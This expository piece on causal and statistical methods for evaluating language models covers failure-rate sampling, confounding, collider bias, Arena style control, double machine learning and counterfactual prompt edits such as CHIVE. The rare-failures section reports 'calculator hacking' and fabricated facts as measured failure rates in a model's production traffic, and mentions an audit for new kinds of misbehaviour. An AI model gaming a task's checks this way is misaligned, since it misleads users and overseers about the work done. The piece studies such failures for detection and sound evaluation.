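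For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, then, a sample of n replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs at a rate of about 3/n. For WildBench's 1,024 tasks, that rate is 3/1,024, or about 0.29%, which is roughly one reply in 340.

The table applies the formula to the 0.003% example and to three rates that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4's production traffic.

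| Failure | Cases per 100,000 replies | Chance of a case in 1,024 | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 3 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Of the 20 categories in that study, only fabricated facts was common enough to have a 95% chance of appearing in 1,024 random replies. WildBench's tasks are not a random sample, so its chances differ. Its difficulty filter may make some failures more likely to appear, while the exclusion of toxic conversations makes others less likely. Still, a clean result on 1,024 tasks is not evidence that a model is free of failures at the rates in the upper rows. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, even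 a 0.003% failure rate would mean 78,000 failures a day.

Running each of WildBench's 1,024 tasks a hundred times would produce 102,400 replies, but these would be less useful for finding failures than replies to 102,400 different conversations. Repetition helps catch a failure that occurs at random and could follow almost any prompt, but not one that is triggered only by an unusual kind of request that none of the tasks contains.

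The formula also holds only if someone recognises the failure when it appears. An audit that catches half the cases needs 200,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of catching one. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 will produce about ten false alarms in 100,000 replies, mixed in with the three real cases. Even one confirmed case gives little information about the rate, because one case in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

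For this reason, Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they looked for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's production conversations. They assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such types. They calculated that each type would have to occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations to keep the risk of missing any of them below 5%. This is almost the same as Sheahan and Carroll's figure, but it took seven times as many conversations to reach because it required ten appearances instead of one. The audit found no new type, which is reassuring about failures above this rate if the assumption about the audit holds, but the calculation cannot test that assumption.

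### From a failure to its cause

Each case of calculator hacking comes with a complete prefix. Suppose the user asked for the current prices of three laptops and their total, and insisted on sources. Any one of these requests could have triggered the behaviour, or it might have needed all three. A hundred such conversations would show which features are common, but users who want recent prices may also tend to want totals and sources. The conversations alone do not separate these explanations, so a method called CHIVE is needed to look for the causes of failures that researchers have already discovered.

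The cause of a failure may lie outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues attribute their poor forecast to their replay software. If they are right, the same model given the same kinds of conversation engaged in calculator hacking far more often in one software environment than in another, and nobody could have learned that by reading the prompts.

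## Why does a score gap between kinds of real prompts not reveal its cause?

Every model answers the same 1,024 WildBench prompts, so no model can score higher because it got easier tasks. Comparing results task by task also makes the estimated gap more precise. For example, if one model passed 60% of the tasks and another passed 55%, and each had taken a separate random set of 1,024 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point gap would be about 4.3 points. If they took the same tasks, and the better model alone passed 10% while the other alone passed 5%, the margin would be about 2.4 points. It shrinks because the models agree on the remaining 85% of tasks, which add almost no noise.

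The result still holds only for that set of prompts and that judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examines how rankings based on Chatbot Arena votes change with the category of prompt. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. To explain those wins, the study used a language model to suggest why users preferred the winning replies. These suggestions are after-the-fact guesses that are worth testing.

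A researcher might instead sort the 1,024 tasks by the user's mood and find that a model does worse for frustrated users. The two groups contain different tasks from different people, and nobody assigned the moods, so any other difference between the groups could explain the gap.

### A gap of 24 points with no effect

In an invented example, a model passes 40% of debugging tasks and 80% of writing tasks, whatever the user's mood. Debugging makes up 80% of frustrated users' requests and 20% of calm users' requests.

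| Users | Share of debugging | Pass rate, debugging | Pass rate, writing | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 80% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Calm | 20% | 40% | 80% | 72% |

The overall rates are 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48 and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 72. The gap is 24 points even though mood has no effect. A developer who saw only the last column might train the model to handle annoyed people better, but this would not improve the scores.

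A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects, makes the mistake easier to find. In this example, one arrow goes from the type of task to the user's mood, because hard bugs annoy people, and another goes from the type of task to the result, because this model is bad at debugging. No arrow goes from mood to the result, but the two are still associated because a path leads from mood back to the task and then forward to the result. Statisticians call this a back-door path. Comparing frustrated and calm users on the same type of task blocks this path, and the gap disappears.

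Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose the model did 5 points better for frustrated users than for calm users on both types of task, passing 45% and 85%. Its overall rate for frustrated users would be 53%, 19 points below its rate for calm users. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical traps for language models, includes artificial medical data in which a drug looks beneficial overall but is harmful in every age group.

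*De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates this kind of confounding from cases where the effect itself differs between groups. For instance, frustration might lower the pass rate on debugging tasks and raise it on writing tasks. No single number would then describe the effect of frustration, and an average would depend on how many debugging tasks the benchmark included.

The size of the false gap is easy to calculate when the confounder is a yes-or-no property that changes the pass rate equally in both groups:

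false gap = (change in pass rate due to the confounder) × (difference in how common it is).

Debugging lowers the pass rate by 40 points and is 60 percentage points more common among frustrated users, so their prompts would score 24 points lower (−40 × 0.6 = −24) even if frustration itself had no effect.

Nobody could discover this from the two overall scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that total scores don't provide enough evidence to find confounders, and they have started OpenEval, a repository of results on individual test items. With such results, a researcher could split the invented scores by type of task and see the gap disappear. But this works only if someone considered type of task as a possible explanation and labelled the items by it. Item-level data don't include the user's skill or purpose unless someone recorded them.

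*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) looked for prompt features that correlate with better replies. In 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, where four models answered each prompt and GPT-4 graded the replies, more varied vocabulary went with better replies, with a correlation of 0.257. Prompt length accounted for most of this correlation, so it is weak evidence that varying the vocabulary would improve replies. The survey measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer and repeats words, and longer prompts got worse replies. With word count held fixed, the correlation dropped to 0.024. In a second dataset, where people rated the replies, it dropped from 0.150 to −0.017.

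Some associations held in both datasets even among prompts of equal length. For example, prompts with more numerals got lower grades. This doesn't show that numerals cause bad replies, because prompts with many numbers may ask for harder things, such as calculations.

### Filters can create associations

The debugging example assumed that the tasks were a fair sample of what people ask. Benchmarks mined from real conversations usually aren't, because their makers remove easy prompts. Removing them can make properties correlated in the benchmark that were unrelated in the original log.

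Suppose a log has 1,000 prompts. Half are long, half need specialist knowledge, and the two properties are independent. The filter keeps only difficult prompts, defined as those that are long, need specialist knowledge, or both.

| | Specialist | Not specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 250 kept | 250 kept |
| Short | 250 kept | 250 removed |

Every remaining short prompt requires specialist knowledge, compared with half of the long ones. Length and specialist knowledge were uncorrelated in the log, but their correlation in the benchmark is −0.5.

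This can produce a false gap in scores. Suppose a model passes 40% of specialist prompts and 80% of the others, regardless of length. In the full log, half of the long prompts and half of the short ones are specialist, so the model passes 60% of each. In the benchmark, half of the long prompts but all of the short ones are specialist, so it passes 60% of the long prompts and only 40% of the short ones. Longer prompts therefore seem to raise the pass rate by 20 points.

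In the causal graph, length and specialist knowledge both have arrows into "kept in the benchmark", which makes it a collider, a variable where arrows meet. Selecting on a collider creates a false association, unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes one. Labelling the specialist prompts would help only partly. The researcher could compare long and short specialist prompts and correctly find no difference, but could not make the same comparison among the other prompts because the filter removed all the short ones.

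WildBench's filter is less drastic because it removed a task only if all three rating models found it easy, and because their ratings reflected more than two properties. The distortion is therefore probably smaller than in the example, but nobody can calculate it from the 1,024 tasks alone. Researchers could measure it by running the same models on a sample of the discarded prompts.

### Some combinations hardly occur

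Researchers can try to control for several confounders by comparing only prompts that match on all of them. For example, they could label whether each of WildBench's 1,024 tasks is long, involves code, needs specialist knowledge, continues an earlier conversation, or comes from a frustrated user. These five yes-or-no properties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or cells, with an average of 32 tasks each.

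For two cells of n tasks with pass rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n).

With n = 32, the margin is 0.245, or about 24 points. Random variation could easily hide a real effect as large as the false one in the debugging example. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 770 tasks per cell, or nearly 25,000 in all.

Thirty-two is also only an average. If each property occurred independently in one prompt out of five, we would expect 1,024 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.3, tasks to have all five. But properties of prompts are often far from independent. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate high-quality prompts on 21 properties, and 17 of the 210 possible pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7. Some of this correlation may come from the rater instead of the prompts, since one model gave all the ratings. Still, code,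 length and annoyance probably do occur together in some prompts, such as bug reports.

A researcher can avoid tiny cells by assuming that each property changes the pass rate by the same amount whatever the other properties are. All 1,024 tasks then help estimate each effect, and for a property that half the tasks have, the margin of error falls to about 6 points. But the assumption may be wrong. Frustration might affect the pass rate only when the user is also asking about code, and the estimate would average that effect over tasks where it doesn't exist.

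Correlation between properties also cancels much of this gain. If two properties have a correlation of r, the margin for each grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1.4, which turns 6 points into almost 9. The published figures for vocabulary and word count in UltraFeedback imply a correlation of about −0.92, which gives a factor of 2.5. Prompts that are both long and varied by this measure are so rare that the data contain little information about the effect of variety alone.

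### Labels and moods

WildChat didn't record moods, so researchers would have to ask a language model to label each prompt afterwards. Even random labeling errors would distort the results. If half the users are frustrated and the labels are right 80% of the time, 20% of each group is mislabeled, and a true effect of 10 points appears as a gap of 6.

Mistakes in labelling a confounder distort the comparison more. If the moods in the debugging example are labelled perfectly but the type of task is wrong 20% of the time, 94% of the frustrated users' prompts labelled "debugging" really are debugging, because these users bring so many debugging tasks. Only 50% of the calm users' prompts with that label are, because calm users bring so many writing tasks that the mislabelled ones make up half the group. The model passes about 42% of the tasks in the frustrated group and 60% in the calm one. The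 gap is about the same size among prompts labelled "writing". A researcher who compared moods within each type of task would still find a false gap of almost 18 points, down from 24.

The labeling mistakes may not be random, either. "It still doesn't work" could be a complaint or a plain description of a bug, and a model that always labeled it as frustration would make frustration and debugging look more closely linked than they are.

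A user's mood can also result from what happened earlier in the conversation. The spreadsheet user quoted by Lin and colleagues complained because the chatbot had given the same formula twice. The complaint shows both that the user was annoyed and that an earlier model had failed at the task. Prefixes from frustrated users are therefore likely to contain harder problems, along with bad replies that the new model has to work around. A low score on them might be due to the difficulty of the problem, the bad replies or the tone of the complaint.

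### Do more constraints make models fail?

The G20 essay has several constraints, including length, style and historical references. In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied how well models handle such requests. They took the first message of each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed coding, toxic and non-English requests. A Llama model picked out the 10% that most clearly asked for text with constraints, and another split each of these requests into a list of constraints. The resulting benchmark, WildIFEval, has 11,813 requests with up to eight constraints each.

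The second Llama model also served as the judge. It judged, yes or no, whether the reply met each constraint, and the score is the share of constraints met. One user asked for a 100-word summary explaining computer science to a high school student. A reply that suits the student but misses the length scores 0.5. The best of the 14 models tested averaged 0.65, and every model's score fell as the number of constraints rose.

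Requests with six constraints differ from requests with two in more than the number of constraints, so a score gap between them does not show that adding a constraint makes a model worse at meeting the others. Lior and colleagues controlled for one of these differences, the mix of constraint types. They sorted constraints into eight types and found that every model did markedly worse on length than on the rest, and that the mix of types changes with the number of constraints.

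A score can fall because the mix of constraints changes, even if the model is equally good at each type. Suppose a model meets 40% of length constraints and 70% of all others. If length makes up 10% of the constraints in short lists and 30% in long ones, the score falls from 67% to 61%. Lior and colleagues therefore averaged the scores within each type and gave the types equal weight. In this simplified example with two types, that gives 55% for both short and long lists. In their data, even after this adjustment, scores still fell as lists got longer.

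Weighting constraint types equally can't correct for differences within a type. A limit of 150 words and a demand for a story of 16,000 characters are both length constraints, but the second is much harder to meet. Some constraints also tend to appear together. Users who assign the chatbot a persona often specify a tone too, but seldom a length or format. Long and short lists of constraints may therefore differ in which constraints a model has to meet together.

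Some of the requests with many constraints were attempts to trick the model into saying something it shouldn't. A model that refuses such a request will fail most of its constraints because of the request's content, not the number of constraints. Other requests needed obscure knowledge, such as the spells in Dungeons & Dragons. If these were more common among requests with many constraints, they would also lower that group's scores.

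Even the number of constraints depends partly on the labeller. For one literature review request, the list has separate entries for keeping it "concise and academic" and for staying within 150 words. Another labeller might have merged the demands for brevity. People who checked 100 of the lists gave them average ratings of 4.6 to 4.8 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and independence. The check on the judge was weaker. People agreed with it on 15 of 20 replies, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 51% to 91%. If the judge makes more mistakes on complicated requests, scores could fall on those requests even if the replies are just as good.

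Lior and colleagues score the share of constraints met, which avoids one misleading drop in scores. If a reply had to meet every constraint to pass, scores would fall as the number of constraints grew, even if no single constraint became harder. For example, a model that meets each constraint 65% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them 42% of the time with two constraints, 18% with four and 3% with eight.

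Lior and colleagues acknowledge that building requests from chosen constraints allows a more controlled analysis, while real requests cover a wider range but are noisy. To find out whether a fifth constraint causes failures, a researcher would need the same request with and without it.

### Adjusting with regression

Economists and epidemiologists often can't assign the factor they care about, so they measure the confounders and adjust for them. In the debugging example, the adjustment is simple. Compare moods within each type of task and average the differences, weighted by how common each type is:

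0.5 × (40 − 40) + 0.5 × (80 − 80) = 0.

Regression extends this to many properties at once. For a pass-or-fail result with probability p, a common version is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bA + c₁X₁ + … + cₖXₖ,

where A is the factor under study, X₁ to Xₖ are the other recorded properties, and a computer finds the coefficients that best fit the data. The coefficient b describes how the odds of passing differ between frustrated and calm users whose prompts are alike in every X.

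Reading b as an effect assumes that the X's include every confounder, that the formula has roughly the right shape, and that both moods occur among otherwise similar prompts. It also assumes that the X's leave out anything the factor itself changes. Suppose expert users write longer prompts, and longer prompts get better replies. Length is then a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect, and holding it fixed removes part of the benefit of expertise. The researcher can't tell from the data alone whether length is a mediator or a confounder, and the same regression will run either way, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how the prompts came about.

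Chatbot Arena uses a regression of this kind to separate the style of replies from their substance. LMSYS introduced it in *Does style matter?* (2024), after people had asked why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, style control adds terms to the site's usual ranking formula for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists:

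P(left reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + γ₁Z₁ + … + γ₄Z₄))),

where d is again the difference between the models' scores and each Z is a difference in style. For length, Z depends on the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

With terms for length and formatting included, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first on hard prompts. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

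The platform draws models at random, which keeps confounders out of the comparison between them. Style control also estimates how people would have voted had the replies been equally long, and confounders can affect that estimate because nobody assigned the lengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their analysis is still observational. For example, explaining the reasoning step by step makes a reply both longer and better. The regression may then attribute to length some votes that were due to the reasoning, and rank the model too low. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena later added a control for sentiment, with the same warning that positive replies may also be better.

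AlpacaEval has a similar correction, which has been partly tested. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat length as a mediator between the model and the judge's verdict. They fit a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result is meant to estimate how often a model would win if its replies were as long as the baseline's.

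Dubois and colleagues then varied response length by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. If the instructions changed only length, a correction that completely removed the influence of length should give a model the same win rate under both.

| Model | Plain win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
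| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |

The length correction removed almost all of the range in win rate for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Its concise replies may have left out useful information and so deserved a lower win rate, or the regression may have misjudged how much length mattered for that model. The correction still made the benchmark more useful for ranking models, raising its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

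Regression is least reliable where the data contain no suitable comparisons. If a model always writes much longer replies than the baseline, there are no cases of equal length, so the corrected win rate has to be extrapolated beyond the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this and says the problem may have distorted some of the paper's own results. It suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers, which would replace part of the statistical adjustment with an intervention.

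### Double machine learning

A regression formula can also be unable to fit the pattern in the data. Chatbot Arena's formula gives each model one score, but people's preferences may go in a circle, with model A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce that, so the best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

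Double machine learning avoids committing to a simple formula. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe it as predicting both the outcome and the factor with any flexible model, and then estimating the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. Applied to mood, it would work as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the result Y from the other properties X, without using mood. Call the prediction m(X).
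2. Train another to predict the probability that the user is frustrated from the same properties. Call it e(X).
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value and see whether the leftovers move together.

If the effect is the same for every kind of prompt, the estimate is

Σ (A − e(X)) (Y − m(X)) / Σ (A − e(X))²,

with the sums running over all prompts. In practice researchers train the two predictors on one part of the data and calculate the leftovers on another, so that the predictors can't simply memorise the answers.

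In the debugging example, with equally many frustrated and calm users, e is 0.8 for debugging tasks and 0.2 for writing tasks, while m is 0.4 and 0.8. A frustrated user with a bug has a leftover mood of 0.2, and a calm one has −0.8. But the leftover results average zero for both frustrated and calm users, because the model passes 40% of debugging tasks regardless of mood. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct, and ordinary regression would also find this. The newer method has an advantage when X contains hundreds of properties that interact in unknown ways, because small errors in either prediction then affect the estimate much less.

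In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) apply the method to ranking models. Their version can score each model by its average chance of beating the others, which remains meaningful even when preferences are circular. It can also combine many cheap verdicts from an LLM judge with fewer human votes. It assumes positivity, which means that every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. It also assumes that whether a vote is missing depends only on recorded information, and not, for instance, on how annoying the replies were.

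Positivity is easy to meet when a platform picks the models, but much harder when the factor is a property of the prompt. To rule out hidden confounders, a researcher would like X to contain the prompt's full text, but that text usually determines the label. A user who writes "I've asked five times and I'm sick of this" is frustrated, so e(X) is 1, the leftover mood is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the estimate. Leaving such phrases out of X restores some variation, but the researcher then has to decide which words express the mood and which describe the problem, and some phrases, such as "asked five times", do both.

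Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues distinguish identification, which is whether the data could reveal the effect under stated assumptions, from estimation, which is how to calculate it well. Double machine learning helps with estimation. In their example of failed identification, an LLM judge favours long replies and there are no human grades to compare it against. Collecting more verdicts would measure the judge's preferences more precisely but give no better idea of what users prefer. Similarly, ten times as many WildChat prompts would narrow the margin of error around the 24-point gap, but would not bring the gap closer to zero unless someone also recorded the type of task.

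They list hidden confounders and rarely observed combinations among the open problems. They recommend sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. The formula for the false gap gives a rough version of this estimate. Suppose that a 10-point gap remains between frustrated and calm users after every available adjustment. A hidden property that lowers the pass rate by 40 points, as debugging did, would explain the whole gap if it were 25 percentage points more common among frustrated users. Problem difficulty could well be such a property, since people are more likely to be frustrated by problems that a chatbot has already failed to solve.

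## Can one factor be isolated by editing a real prompt?

A researcher can take one real prompt, change one thing in it and give both versions to the same model. Researchers call a change meant to alter only one factor a counterfactual edit. The task and the user's other words stay the same, so they can't confound the comparison as they could if the prompts came from different users.

The researcher samples many replies to each version. If p(x) is the share of replies to prompt x that show some behaviour, and x′ is the edited prompt, the effect of the edit is

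p(x′) − p(x).

This is the difference between two potential outcomes for a single prompt, which a log alone can't supply.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It looks for odd behaviour in replies to real prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

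One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script included a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said the results ran from 2 to 9.

CHIVE begins by sampling 30 replies to each prompt. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, and the rest from three public datasets that add tools or standing instructions. To limit templated requests, Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters.

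A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, in this case whether the reply treats max as the upper limit of the results. The question then stays fixed so that every experiment uses the same definition of the mistake.

Opus then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of replies, and a smaller model answers the fixed question about each reply. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies to the original prompt. When Opus renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else in the script, Gemma made it in 1 of 30, a drop of 83 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 14. The names upper and lower also triggered the mistake, while multiplier and offset suppressed it.

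Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. Renaming parameters doesn't change what a program does, so the correct answer was the same for both versions. Someone with only the log might have blamed the script's length or Gemma's arithmetic.

Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. It checks whether each edit matches its description and whether the experiments isolate the claimed cause. In the main runs, the judge was a fresh copy of Opus, so it may have missed the same problems as the investigator, although Karvonen and colleagues call it independent.

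A full investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. At that price CHIVE can look into thousands of behaviours, including ones whose causes nobody would have thought to label. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, for example, Gemma looked up a channel called xqc that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared only as a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing it there stopped the behaviour.

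### Which edits count as causes?

With thirty replies per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 25 percentage points when a behaviour appears in about half the replies. Karvonen and colleagues therefore kept only clear results. They turned each selected experiment into a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded anything in between. The false claims are still plausible, since the investigator had thought each edit promising enough to try.

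They then filtered the claims. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced the following numbers.

| Stage | Claims left |
|---|---|
| All claims | 4,433 |
| Concrete cause, with equal numbers of true and false claims | 1,637 |
| Result held when an agent made the edit again from its description | 1,433 |
| Edit changed only one factor | 1,294 |

The first filter removes vague causes, such as some combination of story elements that leads a model to choose a particular name for a character. The last filter targets confounded edits, where the investigator tested several changes together or accidentally altered something else while rewriting a long prompt. A language model compared the two versions of each prompt without access to the result and flagged about a tenth of the edits, though it probably missed some confounded ones.

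These filters make the remaining claims more trustworthy, but they also favour behaviour with a simple cause. More capable models produced fewer such cases. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B yielded 1,076 claims from the same prompts.

### Can anyone predict the result without running the edit?

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into text or labelled features. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Without a tool, it gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one 81.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With a tool, the figure was between 80.8% and 81.2%. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse.

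The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, attributed the behaviour to the feature in only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The predictor therefore had to guess at causes from what appeared together.

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies of models trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read internal activity, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment. Their result is a reason to run the edit whenever possible and to be careful with these tools otherwise.

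Training a model on the results of such experiments helped it predict how edits would change its own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same results predicted those changes equally well, so the first model's predictions don't seem to have relied on any special access to its own workings.

### Every edit also changes the wording

Even a clean edit changes some words, and a model may react to the new words instead of the factor they express. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, chosen because the patient's gender should not matter. When they swapped the gender, an 8-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference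 was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure is not good evidence of gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender may therefore have a small effect of its own on the larger model, but the 7.4% figure alone would greatly overstate it.

Epidemiologists face this problem when a treatment comes in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some supplement breast milk with other food, so "starting" has no single effect on a baby's weight. The assumption that such differences don't matter is called treatment variation irrelevance. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*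 explains that when this assumption fails, one person can have several potential outcomes under nominally the same treatment.

For prompts, let Y(a, v) be the result when a researcher sets a factor to the value a using the wording v. Treatment variation irrelevance requires

Y(a, v) = Y(a, v′)

for any two wordings v and v′ that express the value a. Only then does Y(a) have a definite meaning. A researcher can make a patient female by writing "female", by changing the pronouns or by changing a name. If the model responds differently to these edits, "the effect of gender" depends on which one the researcher picked.

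Wording can determine whether another factor has any effect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), discusses a request for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. How often it chose each meaning differed between two user names. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the replies the same for both names.

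### Paraphrases as a baseline

Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. They measure the share of tokens the targeted edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changes about the same share. In one case, a gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

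The size of the paraphrase matters because a model's answers change more when more of the prompt changes. On one medical question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped about 6% of a model's answers, while those that changed 60% flipped about 14%. If a large targeted edit were compared with a small paraphrase, the edit would therefore seem to have an effect beyond that of rewording, even if it had no such effect.

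The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changes:

flip rate = (number of prompts with a different answer after the edit) / N.

But this misses smaller shifts. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate doesn't change. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities P before the edit and Q after it:

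JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pₖ log₂(Pₖ/Mₖ) + ½ Σ Qₖ log₂(Qₖ/Mₖ),

where the sums run over the possible answers and M is the average of P and Q. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Let xᵢ be an original prompt, xᵢ′ the version with the targeted edit and xᵢ″ the paraphrase. With d as the divergence between a model's answers to two prompts, the quantity to test is

Dᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″).

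A paired t-test divides the average of the Dᵢ by its standard error, s/√N, where s is their standard deviation. A large positive result means that the targeted edit changed the answers more than the paraphrase did. Pairing helps because almost any edit to some questions changes a model's answers. Those questions raise both distances, and subtracting one distance from the other removes much of their influence.

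Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that edits to gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Its three questions are whether a patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic or needs resources such as lab tests. The reanalysis used 100 cases and consisted of 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five measures. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all involving the smaller model and "colourful" edits, which added exclamations and words such as "really". None of the gender edits had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing.

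The method can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model's answers flipped 87% of the time, 84 points more often than after a paraphrase. But with 100 cases, the method could easily miss a weak effect. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make a real effect harder to distinguish from the baseline. By contrast, the effect of the colourful edits may have looked bigger than it was, because they often changed so much of the text that GPT-5.2 couldn't produce an equally large paraphrase.

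Sampling more replies doesn't solve the problem of wording. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits only with the model's ordinary variation between runs, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect. Twelve of the 14 did not stand out from paraphrasing. (The two tests also used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.)

This matters for CHIVE, which resamples replies but doesn't pair each edit with a paraphrase of equal size. It has other protections. A 50-point change is far larger than the average effect of a paraphrase on MedQA. Having an agent repeat the edit from a description tests whether the result depends on one exact wording. Edits that leave the behaviour unchanged show that not every change to the prompt affects it. But the investigator tries many edits on prompts chosen for odd behaviour, and some of those prompts may be unusually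 sensitive. Adding a matched paraphrase to each investigation would take only another 30 replies.

### A bias that survives the comparison

Bias-in-Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered words and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. They expected that making a person female would make "professor" less likely, so they tested the direction of the change as well as its size:

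Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor", dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is everything else. For the 32-billion-parameter model, β was about −0.49. A change of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

The models usually predicted the profession with such high confidence that swapping the gender seldom changed their answer. For the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias was still detectable because a gender swap tends to push answers in a consistent direction, while the effects of paraphrases should mostly cancel out.

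Ignoring direction may also explain one of the negative results. DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model makes an important decision about a person. On average, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00. Yang and colleagues found that neither this change nor any of the 13 other demographic changes could be distinguished from paraphrasing, but they tested only the size of the changes. If changing race moved most answers in the same direction, and paraphrasing moved them equally far in random directions, their test would find no difference, but a test of direction might.

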